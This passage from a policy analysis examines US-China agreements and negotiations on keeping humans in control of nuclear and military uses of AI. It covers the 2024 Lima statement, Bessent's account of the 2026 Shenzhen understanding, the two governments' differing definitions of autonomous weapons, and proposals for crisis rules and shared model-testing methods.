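| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Doing the crew's work once the order arrives | No |

Under the Lima promise, an AI system could replace the crew that carries out a president's launch order, but it could not fire a missile without an order, because no person would have made the decision.

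Mistakes in the early stages can be as dangerous as a bad decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm to be false and did not pass it on to his superiors, as The Diplomat recounted in a July 2024 article on AI and nuclear command. Petrov was working at the second stage and had no authority to launch anything, but his judgment determined what those with that authority were told.

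The RSIS researchers point out that training data for nuclear command systems is scarce, so an AI system doing Petrov's job may do well in simulations but still fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the data to make the system ignore certain threats, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

At the advice stage, the danger comes more from how people react to the machine. A computer's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's, and staff under pressure may rely on it too heavily. Fast recommendations may also leave less time to deliberate or to call the other government.

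### The same words in both readouts

The two governments issued no joint document in Lima, but their separate accounts match. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English text of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses exactly the same words, so diplomats must have settled them in advance. The Lima statement is therefore much firmer than the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, which neither government wrote down.

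The ministry also issued a main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) presents alongside the American one. In the Chinese readout, the presidents "stressed the need" for human control instead of affirming it, a difference that probably means little. A more interesting difference is that it omits the leaders' wish to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way, which both the White House and the ministry's spokesperson included.

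A year earlier, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had said that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*, 2023). That may explain the omission, although the spokesperson used the word freely the next day. Both Chinese accounts included the nuclear sentence, but only one included the broader sentence about military AI.

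The sentence on nuclear weapons requires human control without mentioning AI, although it appears in a passage about AI and Sullivan described it as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. Neither government specified who must have control, how much time that person must have, or what information must come from a source other than a machine. The verb "maintain" implies that people already had control and that nothing needed to change.

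### A year of Chinese reluctance

The idea of limiting AI in the control of nuclear weapons was already being discussed before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. Four days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the two leaders were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, thought any agreement with China would have to be "low-hanging fruit", and that this one would be the easiest to reach.

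Biden left the Woodside summit with only a plan for experts to meet. In February 2024 Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons as an opening gesture. "It's not a huge sacrifice, but is meaningful symbolism," he said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*. The Geneva meeting in May produced no such pledge.

The Diplomat offered two explanations for China's reluctance that summer. The United States had already promised to keep people in control of its own nuclear weapons, so Chinese negotiators would gain nothing new for a matching promise. American restrictions on AI chips may also have made them want more in return. The article called a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop "highly implausible".

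Chinese officials also stayed out of texts that others had drafted. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had refused a few months earlier to join a document from Seoul that ruled out the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for the Chinese. Asked again whether they had moved, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described the agreement as the end of months of reported Chinese resistance.

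The accounts published at the time include no Chinese explanation for the change. But from Beijing's point of view, the setting had improved. The Seoul text would have made China one signatory among many, on terms it had not set. In Lima, Xi spoke as the equal of the American president, at a meeting where he listed treating each other as equals among the lessons of the previous four years. The two governments had also recently co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, which gave the exchange some reciprocity. Biden had two months left in office, so little time remained to make the promise to him.

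Kimmel describes a more formal process in his article on AI talks, writing that the two governments launched a working group in 2024 on "nuclear command and control issues". He gives no source, and the official accounts of the Lima meeting do not support the claim. The White House named several revived military channels, including defence policy talks and meetings on maritime safety, but no group on nuclear command. Xi spoke of more than 20 communication mechanisms and listed their fields, which included agriculture and climate change but not AI or nuclear weapons.

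Sullivan's briefing is even harder to reconcile with a standing group. He said he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that China would decide whether to take any. An official who had just launched a working group would normally mention it then. Kimmel is a former diplomat and may know of a channel that neither government announced, or he may be referring loosely to the officials who negotiated the sentence. **There is no public evidence that a formal working group on nuclear command and control existed in 2024.** Lima should therefore not serve as a precedent for setting one up.

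### Why the promise was easy to make

The agreement took a year even though it required neither side to change its behaviour. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, both governments already favoured the restraint and bargained only over the announcement. China could have delayed to win a concession or to avoid appearing to follow the United States, even if none of its generals wanted to automate a nuclear launch.

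The American preference for human control is well documented. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy, the US government required human involvement in all critical decisions about nuclear use. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to prevent AI from initiating a launch. The Chinese preference is harder to document but plausible. Wang thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and a ruler who has concentrated power in himself has little reason to leave the most important decision to a computer.

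The promise covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither military had to give up anything it was likely to want. Both could go on using AI to read satellite images, assess warnings and plan strikes. A wider promise would have forced generals and engineers to say, in front of a rival, which of these uses they were willing to give up.

The agreement also needed no inspectors, because neither side had a reason to cheat. This helped, because both countries would strongly resist letting foreigners inspect the software in their nuclear command centres.

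The drafting also helped. Diplomats who want to ban a technology have to define it, and definitions of autonomous weapons are contentious. China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and cannot be switched off, which according to Breaking Defense excludes the vast majority of systems that any military might build. The negotiators in Lima avoided this problem by requiring human control rather than banning a type of machine. The resulting text fitted in one sentence, without a definition of AI or a list of systems.

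The two presidents could then announce that sentence on their own authority. American law arguably stops a president from accepting binding limits of this kind without Congress, but it doesn't stop him from affirming a principle. Xi faced no such obstacle. Leaders also like to leave a summit with a result, and a sentence about preventing machines from starting a nuclear war is easy to explain to the public.

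### Why the size of China's arsenal stayed off limits

Nuclear weapons in general are still a difficult subject. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which covers the practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He classed the new statement as risk reduction.

Chinese officials have refused for years to join talks on limiting nuclear arsenals. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and American officials want China to join whatever replaces it. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but the Pentagon projected in 2025 that it would have about 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

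A limit on warheads would have none of the features that made the Lima promise easy. China wants more weapons, so it would have to give up something it values. A freeze at current numbers would keep its arsenal permanently smaller than those of the United States and Russia, while an equal ceiling would either require deep American and Russian cuts or let China build many more weapons. Each side would want to count the other's warheads. Negotiators would have to decide which weapons to include, and a binding text would need the US Senate's approval.

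Xi has called for abolishing nuclear weapons, but without setting a date, so his position places no limit on what China builds now. In Shenzhen in November 2026, he told Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin that nuclear weapons should eventually be "prohibited" and "eliminated", according to *Trump, Xi, Putin conclude historic meeting on Ukraine war, nuclear arm* (2026). He had said similar things before while China expanded its programme. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that Bessent said after the summit that there had been a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons. The leaders' written declaration, however, included nothing about numbers.

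The former American officials whom Kimmel polled rated "nuclear risk" as one of only two feasible topics, and he noted that it had already led to an agreement under Biden. Anyone planning the next round of AI talks can take that agreement as good evidence that the two governments can discuss who makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is weak evidence that they can discuss warning systems and no evidence that they can discuss warheads.

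### How much the promise is worth

Critics can fairly call the Lima statement symbolic. Sullivan himself said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He defended the statement as a foundation, saying "you need to start somewhere". He was concerned about the long-term danger that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to agree on almost anything in either field.

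Little has followed from the agreement so far. Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance the Trump administration would carry it forward, and official AI talks lapsed soon afterwards. The clearest later use of the sentence came in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly cited it and urged other states to make similar declarations.

Shared declarations can accompany serious negotiations, but they don't seem to produce them. The 1980s offer some support to defenders of symbolic statements. In November 1985 the American and Soviet governments declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. But they were already negotiating over missiles when they made the declaration. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated the sentence in January 2022 in the *Joint statement of the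 leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2022), and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

The lack of verification matters little while neither government wants to cheat, but it makes the Lima statement least reliable in the kind of crisis where the statement would matter most. In such a crisis, a government might come to fear that an enemy's first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. It would then have a motive to break its promise and let a machine retaliate in their place, and the other side would have no way of seeing that its motives had changed.

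The strongest criticism is that the promise does not cover AI used for warning and advice, so a leader may keep full formal control and still have no real choice. The Diplomat gives an example from conventional war, Israel's Lavender system, which used AI to identify people as targets in Gaza. Human operators approved each strike, but they reportedly spent only about 20 seconds on it and often acted as a "rubber stamp".

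Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the earlier stages. Suppose a sensor raises a false alarm, a launch order follows unless somebody catches the mistake, and each check works independently of the others.

*Illustration: false alarms that end in a launch order*

| Who checks the alarm | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| An officer, an adviser and the leader, who each catch 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
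| Software that passes on every alarm, then a leader who catches 90% | 1 in 10 |
| Software that passes on every alarm, then a hurried leader who catches 50% | 1 in 2 |
| Software that catches 99%, then a hurried leader who catches 50% | 1 in 200 |

A human makes the decision in every row, so all of them are consistent with the Lima statement, but the risk in the third row is 500 times that in the first. Real checks are also less independent than these, because the adviser and the leader may both be looking at the same faulty screen.

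Writers cite Petrov's case as proof that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, but the Lima promise would not have required a human in his job. If software had replaced him in 1983 and forwarded the alarm, and the Soviet leadership had then ordered a strike, humans would still have made the decision.

Defenders of the narrow promise can point to the last row of the table. Good software at the warning stage might make a false alarm less likely to reach the leader, so a rule that excluded AI from warning could increase the danger. It is hard to establish whether the software is good enough because there is so little data to test it on. This is still a reasonable argument against a blanket ban, but it gives little reason to avoid discussing the subject.

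The agreement's narrow scope also has a practical defence. The Diplomat suggested in 2024 that negotiators should seek agreement on individual stages of the "loop" rather than treat it as a single thing. The United States might, for example, require full human control over its nuclear targeting in return for a Chinese commitment on the final decision. The Lima statement covers one of those stages without the trade. Warning assessment would be the most valuable stage to discuss next. The two governments could tell each other whether a person must confirm every alarm before it reaches the leader. This would reveal a rule but not how the sensors work, though it would still disclose more than anything in the Lima statement.

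### The other nuclear powers

In 2022, two years before Lima, the United States, Britain and France made a wider commitment to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" extends the commitment to the warning and advice on which a decision depends, and "executing" extends it to transmission and launch. The commitment doesn't exclude AI from any of these stages, and each government can judge for itself which actions are critical.

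American diplomats then tried to spread the idea by including a statement based on the commitment in the February 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles for other states to endorse. By November they had removed the statement. According to Breaking Defense, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that many states had welcomed the passage but that the subject needed much more discussion, and she didn't want it to become a "stumbling block". Even governments willing to join an American initiative found the nuclear passage harder to agree on than the rest.

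The UN General Assembly made a more ambitious attempt on 1 December 2025. Its non-binding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to explain voluntarily how they put those policies into practice. The resolution took note of the Lima statement and of the wider French and British policy, but mentioned the United States only in connection with Lima.

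The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no state with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained.

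| Text | Nuclear-armed states behind it | Stages it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitment, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Critical actions before, during and after the decision |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | None | The whole system |

Britain and France voted against a demand close to their own declared policy, so these votes don't mean that the nine governments want machines to launch their missiles. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out some of the risks and did not account for how differently nuclear states run these systems and disclose information about them.

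The American vote also had a broader motive. The US delegation warned against creating "a global governance regime" for military AI when it addressed a companion resolution on the subject, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* presents the vote on the nuclear text as part of the same outlook. The RSIS researchers think the nuclear states opposed even a non-binding text because it could create expectations about their conduct. That seems right, since a government has less freedom to interpret a promise written by 118 other states than one it wrote itself.

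Russia objected on procedural grounds. Its diplomats said it was too early for the General Assembly to take up the subject because the nuclear states had not yet discussed it among themselves. The Assembly cited declarations from the other four permanent members of the Security Council, but none from Russia. Russia has therefore not joined any UN-recognised commitment of this kind, though it has not ruled out discussing one.

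The Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026 offered an obvious opportunity, since Trump, Xi and Putin all attended. The last of the four points in their joint declaration is about nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated the sentence from 1985 and said their countries would hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI, human control, warning systems or limits on the three countries' own arsenals.

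Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the nuclear clause as a recycled vow. That description fits the clause's first half, but the promised dialogue is new. It would give Russia the discussion among nuclear states that its diplomats said should come first. Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons would be a natural opening topic, for the same reasons it worked in Lima. However, the declaration sets no date for the dialogue, and Bessent attributed the Shenzhen understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi but not to Putin.

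## Extending the talks to other military uses of AI

After the Shenzhen summit, it seemed possible that Trump and Xi had widened the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to military force in general. On 20 November 2026, the day after the two presidents met, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Mint and other outlets reported that he also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

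Such a commitment would affect far more military activities than the Lima statement does. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on the summit, armed forces use AI to recognise objects in drone footage, analyse intelligence and assess threats. But VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the commitment.

### Bessent's account and the Chinese readout

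Bessent described the understanding in three ways, each amounting to a different promise. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would cover even a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically. Ruling out autonomy in "major" actions would leave minor ones to software. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This concerns only the start of an operation, so a general could comply by approving an offensive and then letting software pick the targets.

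Bessent also used a weaker word than the diplomats in Lima. They wrote that people should keep "control" over the nuclear decision, while he said that people should be "involved", which would include a soldier who watches a screen while software fires.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence follows a passage on narcotics, illegal migration and telephone fraud, and does not mention armed forces. It gives Xi's view, not a joint conclusion. Xinhua did report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it would presumably have reported one on military AI if Xi had wanted the public to hear of it.

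Xinhua's longer Chinese text adds that Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. That version doesn't mention military use either.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must have | Control | Involvement | Control |
| What it applies to | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or only "major" actions | AI in general |
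| Who put it in writing | Both governments | Neither government | China |

Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific one. Xi may equally have agreed to the military point at the meeting and kept it out of the text to avoid committing his generals to wording that nobody had negotiated. Either way, there is little sign that the two militaries prepared it. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, announced it, but he leads on relations with China. The Chinese text names four officials who joined Xi, including the foreign minister and Vice Premier He Lifeng, but no defence official.

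Trump added to the confusion on the same Friday when he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have meant the military understanding, the dialogue as a whole or something new.

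### What the understanding leaves open

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the two governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At least four questions need answers before an officer could follow the rule:

- **What counts as major?** A navy might treat the sinking of an empty patrol boat as a minor loss, while the government that owned the boat called it an act of war.
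- **What does the person have to do?** Centrum.cz asked whether it would be enough to approve a whole operation or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike.
- **Do cyber operations count?** Software that shuts down a power grid fires no weapon, but the damage could exceed that of an air raid.
- **Do defensive systems count?** Many of them are useful only because they react faster than a person can.

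Human approval is hardest to require in missile defence. Suppose a ship detects six missiles 24 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres per second. They will arrive in 30 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each interception can approve only three, and the other three missiles get through. No navy would accept a rule with that result, so a workable promise has to exempt defensive systems or let an officer approve interceptions in advance by switching the system on.

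### Why conventional weapons are harder than nuclear ones

The missile example also shows that automating part of a conventional battle may help a commander win it. The Lima negotiators didn't have to deal with this incentive, because a president gains nothing from letting a computer decide on nuclear war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries do.

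The United States is pursuing a similar advantage. On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, as Frudd reported. Each government would therefore most prefer that the other's forces wait for human approval while its own operate at full speed. The incentives are the same as in the training pause, where both sides cheat unless inspectors are likely to catch them.

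Inspectors would have little evidence to work with. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and ships, but they don't show whether a person is steering a boat by remote control or the boat is steering itself. A software update can switch a boat from one to the other overnight without altering the hull. Even a government that let foreign experts read its code could install a different version after they left.

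Nuclear use comes down to one decision by one leader, so a single sentence could cover it. Conventional forces make thousands of smaller decisions a day, and AI can affect them through a drone's camera, a planning program or a supply system. Much of this software only makes recommendations, so a rule about who decides would not restrict it, even where an overworked officer approves nearly everything it suggests. Liao thinks commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people.

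Discussing military uses of AI in detail gives away secrets. If American officers said which of their systems require a person's approval, Chinese planners would learn where American forces react slowly and could design an attack to exploit the delay.

One condition that helped in Lima still partly holds. Both countries would lose from an accidental war, though each would gain from faster weapons in a war it chose to fight. Talks about accidents and escalation therefore have better prospects than talks about the weapons themselves.

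### What each government calls an autonomous weapon

China's official definition comes from a position paper that its delegation submitted in April 2018 to United Nations talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. The paper lists five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries enough force to kill
- no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task
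- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of the conditions and the target
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected

China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on this category, because hardly any commander would want a weapon that nobody can call off. In a second paper in 2022, the Chinese delegation contrasted such "unacceptable" weapons with "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

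The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if a person is watching and can shut it off. The directive doesn't prohibit such weapons, but they must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most of them before development and again before deployment.

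"Judgment" is a looser requirement than "control", because an officer can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each target. "Appropriate" lets the Pentagon require more supervision for some weapons than for others. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed craft, and it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, including those that protect crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

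| System | American directive, 2023 | Chinese paper, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that picks incoming missiles to shoot down while an officer supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Not autonomous, because the officer can stop it |
| Drone that finds and strikes targets in an area, and that an operator can recall | Autonomous, and needs senior review | Not autonomous, because the operator can recall it |
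| Lethal weapon that attacks indiscriminately, learns as it fights and cannot be stopped | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Uncrewed patrol boat without weapons | Not covered | Not covered, because it isn't lethal |

A joint promise never to let "autonomous weapons" start a fight would therefore restrict the two armed forces very unequally. American lawyers would apply it to many existing and planned systems, while Chinese lawyers could apply it to a category that may contain no weapons at all. The Lima wording avoided this problem, but Bessent's version brings it back because "autonomous" is one of its key terms.

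Neither government is bound to keep its definition. The US directive is an internal policy that a later secretary can rewrite. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human accountability, judgment and skills as the US military adopts AI, but Frudd notes that Congress has not passed them. A law would give Chinese negotiators somewhat more reason to expect American practice to outlast one administration.

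### A collision in disputed waters

A hypothetical collision shows why the definition of "human control" matters. An unarmed, uncrewed American boat is patrolling waters that China claims. An officer on shore approved its route that morning and is now monitoring ten such boats. A Chinese naval ship turns across the boat's path, the boat's software misjudges the turn, and the two collide, drowning two Chinese sailors. The officer could have stopped the boat, but the alert appeared on the screen eight seconds before the impact.

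| What "human control" might require | Was the boat under human control? |
|---|---|
| A person ordered the mission | Yes |
| A person was able to stop the boat | In principle, but with eight seconds to react and nine other boats to watch |
| A person approved the manoeuvre | No |
| A person answers for the result | Yes, if the US Navy holds someone responsible |

American officials would probably point out that an officer had planned the patrol and could have intervened. Chinese officials would reply, also correctly, that software had killed two people and that no human had chosen the turn.

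Suppose a second American boat then approaches to help, and the Chinese ship's automatic gun sinks it. The two governments would switch positions. Beijing would say that the captain had switched the gun on and was responsible for it, and Washington would ask who had approved the shot. Each side wants a loose standard for its own systems and a strict one for its rival's, so neither can be relied on to settle the meaning alone.

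The Shenzhen understanding wouldn't resolve the dispute, because nobody launched a major operation. The official definitions don't help either. The American boat is outside both because it carries no weapons, and the gun isn't autonomous under the Chinese definition because the captain can turn it off. Two sailors could die and a boat could sink, largely because of software, without either government breaking its stated policy on autonomous weapons.

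In the first hour after the collision, whether anyone had intended it would matter more than the meaning of "human control". If American officers could quickly and credibly say that it was unintended, the Chinese captain might leave the gun off when the second boat appeared.

### What the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue agreed

Experts outside government in both countries had been discussing these questions for years before the governments did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy ran a privately funded Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security, which met in neutral countries. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks of May 2024, the dialogue had by then lasted five years, through the pandemic and a change of American president.

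The two teams reached three common positions on weapons:

- Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, especially distinction (attacking military targets and not civilians) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain).
- They should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- People, and not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

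The governments adopted the core of the nuclear position in Lima, months after Brookings published it. The Track 2 meetings may have helped by giving Chinese officials time to get used to the idea. But Washington already had the same policy and had been pressing for the statement, so it is hard to tell how much influence the experts had.

The position on oversight or control hasn't spread as far. It is easier to accept because each government can take "appropriate" to mean whatever it already does. "Oversight or control" also combines two standards that lead to different conclusions about the collision above, where an officer was overseeing the boat but hadn't controlled its turn.

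The teams knew they used terms differently and decided to compile a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they began with six terms: weapons system, unmanned system, autonomous weapons system, lethality, human-machine interaction, and autonomy and automation. They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than writing shared ones, because they didn't want to settle for a lowest common denominator.

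Comparing the two sides' definitions of an autonomous weapon, instead of writing a shared one, was sensible for people without authority to commit anyone. A shared definition would have had to be vague enough to fit both official texts, and it would have hidden the disagreement over the off switch. A side-by-side comparison lets an American official see why a Chinese counterpart can oppose autonomous weapons while China builds systems that Americans call autonomous weapons. It doesn't bring the two policies closer, which only the governments can do.

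### Which proposals are realistic

The simplest step would be to write the Shenzhen understanding down. Trump and Xi could do this at the G20 summit in December, with the same sentence in both readouts, as the two governments did after Lima. Diplomats would probably settle on the narrowest of Bessent's three versions, that a person must be involved in launching any major military operation. Neither president is likely to want software to start a war without him, so this promise would be almost as easy to make as the nuclear one and would change little. But it would establish that Xi had agreed to something about conventional force.

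Sorting crises by how they start and how each side responds would take more work but be more useful. Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Officials could write such scenarios without describing any real weapon.

*Illustration: four kinds of crisis*

| | People decide the response | Software responds automatically |
|---|---|---|
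| **A person's order starts it** | An ordinary crisis, which existing military contacts can handle | A limited move may set off a larger reaction than the person expected |
| **A software error starts it** | The other side must learn quickly that nobody gave an order | Machines on both sides may exchange fire before anyone can call |

A phone call can prevent escalation after a software error if people are deciding how to respond, but it comes too late if software is responding. The two sides would then have to agree in advance to keep their autonomous weapons away from each other or switched off in peacetime encounters. The talks could also cover forged videos. Brookings suggested that the governments discuss which channels to use when a fake made in one country starts to circulate in the other.

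The two militaries already have a suitable forum in their working group on crisis communication and prevention. China's Ministry of National Defense reported in *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) that officers at the group's fourth meeting discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and misjudgment. The ministry's account doesn't mention AI, but the group could add a few AI scenarios without needing a new body or a new mandate from the presidents.

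Agreed rules of conduct for uncrewed systems have the best chance of preventing an accident. The two navies could agree that an uncrewed boat must identify itself as uncrewed, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships and have an operator who answers the radio within a set time. They could also agree not to treat the loss of an uncrewed boat as they would an attack on a crew. Sailors can see from the deck whether a boat keeps its distance, so nobody has to inspect its code. The American and Soviet navies took the same approach to crewed ships in 1972, when they agreed on how ships should behave but did not limit their number or weapons.

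Each side might also keep this restraint if the other did, because neither gains much from accidental collisions. The obstacle is political, since Beijing objects to American military patrols near its coast, and rules that made the patrols safer could also make them look more acceptable. A text that covers only behaviour, and not who may sail where, would have the best chance. The two militaries' working group on maritime safety could draft one.

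Notification of tests is realistic for trials that the other side can see. A government could announce that it will test a group of uncrewed ships in a certain area on certain days, so that foreign crews stay away and don't mistake the trial for an attack. Notification is poorly suited to tests of software alone, because developers run them constantly, the results are secret and the other government couldn't tell whether it had received a full list.

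A general limit on autonomy in conventional weapons is not realistic for now. Both armed forces expect to gain from autonomy, the official definitions of it hardly overlap, and neither side could check the other's software.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested expanding the talks more gradually by building on the nuclear consensus. The main advantage is that officials would start from a sentence that both governments have already accepted and that a Chinese scholar can recommend without appearing to repeat an American demand.

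The talks could extend first to the warning and advice that reach a leader before a nuclear decision, and next to conventional or cyber attacks on the satellites, radars and communication links that nuclear forces depend on. Such an attack might look like the start of a nuclear war, so both countries have a strong interest in ensuring that only a person can order one. A promise to ensure this would be nearly as short as the Lima sentence, and it would restrict AI in a small but dangerous set of operations.

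Extending the talks in this way stops working for military uses less closely connected to nuclear weapons. An attack on an ordinary air base or supply depot has no special link to nuclear war, and by promising to keep people in charge of such attacks, each side would give up speed that it expects to need. Cyber operations would also become harder to include with each extension, because a government that promised to keep people in charge of them would first have to acknowledge that it conducts them.

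## Misuse by third parties and the exchange of testing methods

Criminals and terrorists are an easier subject for the two governments than their own armed forces. Neither wants a group outside its control to have a pathogen, a nerve agent or software that can shut down a power grid, and officials can discuss the threat without describing any weapon of their own. They can also work on the technical question of how a developer can find out, before releasing an AI model, whether it makes such an attack easier. In his September talks with Trump, Xi called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). AI help with weapons also ranked near the top of Kimmel's poll.

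These exchanges become risky when officials share specifics. A general warning that AI could help someone make a chemical weapon reveals nothing sensitive, but it doesn't help testers. A report that a certain model can solve the step at which most amateurs fail is far more useful. However, the other government also learns from it how capable the model is, and anyone who obtains the minutes learns which step to ask about.

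Governments have occasionally shared safety knowledge without revealing sensitive details of their weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, attribute this partly to the early devices being simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information. AI tests are often harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability describes that ability.

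The governments could cooperate in stages, first making a general statement, then agreeing on methods, then running tests in parallel and comparing the results, and finally holding joint exercises in which their experts work on the same problem.

*Illustration: how far each topic could go*

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Flaws in open-source software | Model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | Developers should check for weapons risks before release | Developers should report flaws to the people who can fix them | Advanced models need testing before release |
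| Shared methods | Categories of risk and rules for screening orders | Format and deadlines for reports | How to document a test and check it for errors |
| Parallel work | Each side tests its own models and reports a rating | Each side scans different programs | Both sides test the same downloadable model |
| Joint exercise | Respond to an invented attack | Respond to an invented outbreak of malicious software | Test an unreleased model together |
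| **Likely limit for now** | Rough ratings | Reporting rules | Parallel tests on harmless subjects |

Each stage generally requires more trust than the one before, but an exercise about an invented attack could come early because it reveals so little. Xiao Qian has proposed joint or parallel exercises of this kind, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

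### Biological and chemical weapons

Testers usually want to know a model's **uplift**, the help it gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere. Suppose 100 people without scientific training attempt some planning tasks using only the internet, and 20 succeed. Another 100 also use the model, and 35 succeed, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. American and Chinese officials could exchange that figure, or a rougher one such as "between 10 and 20", without revealing the tasks or the model's answers.

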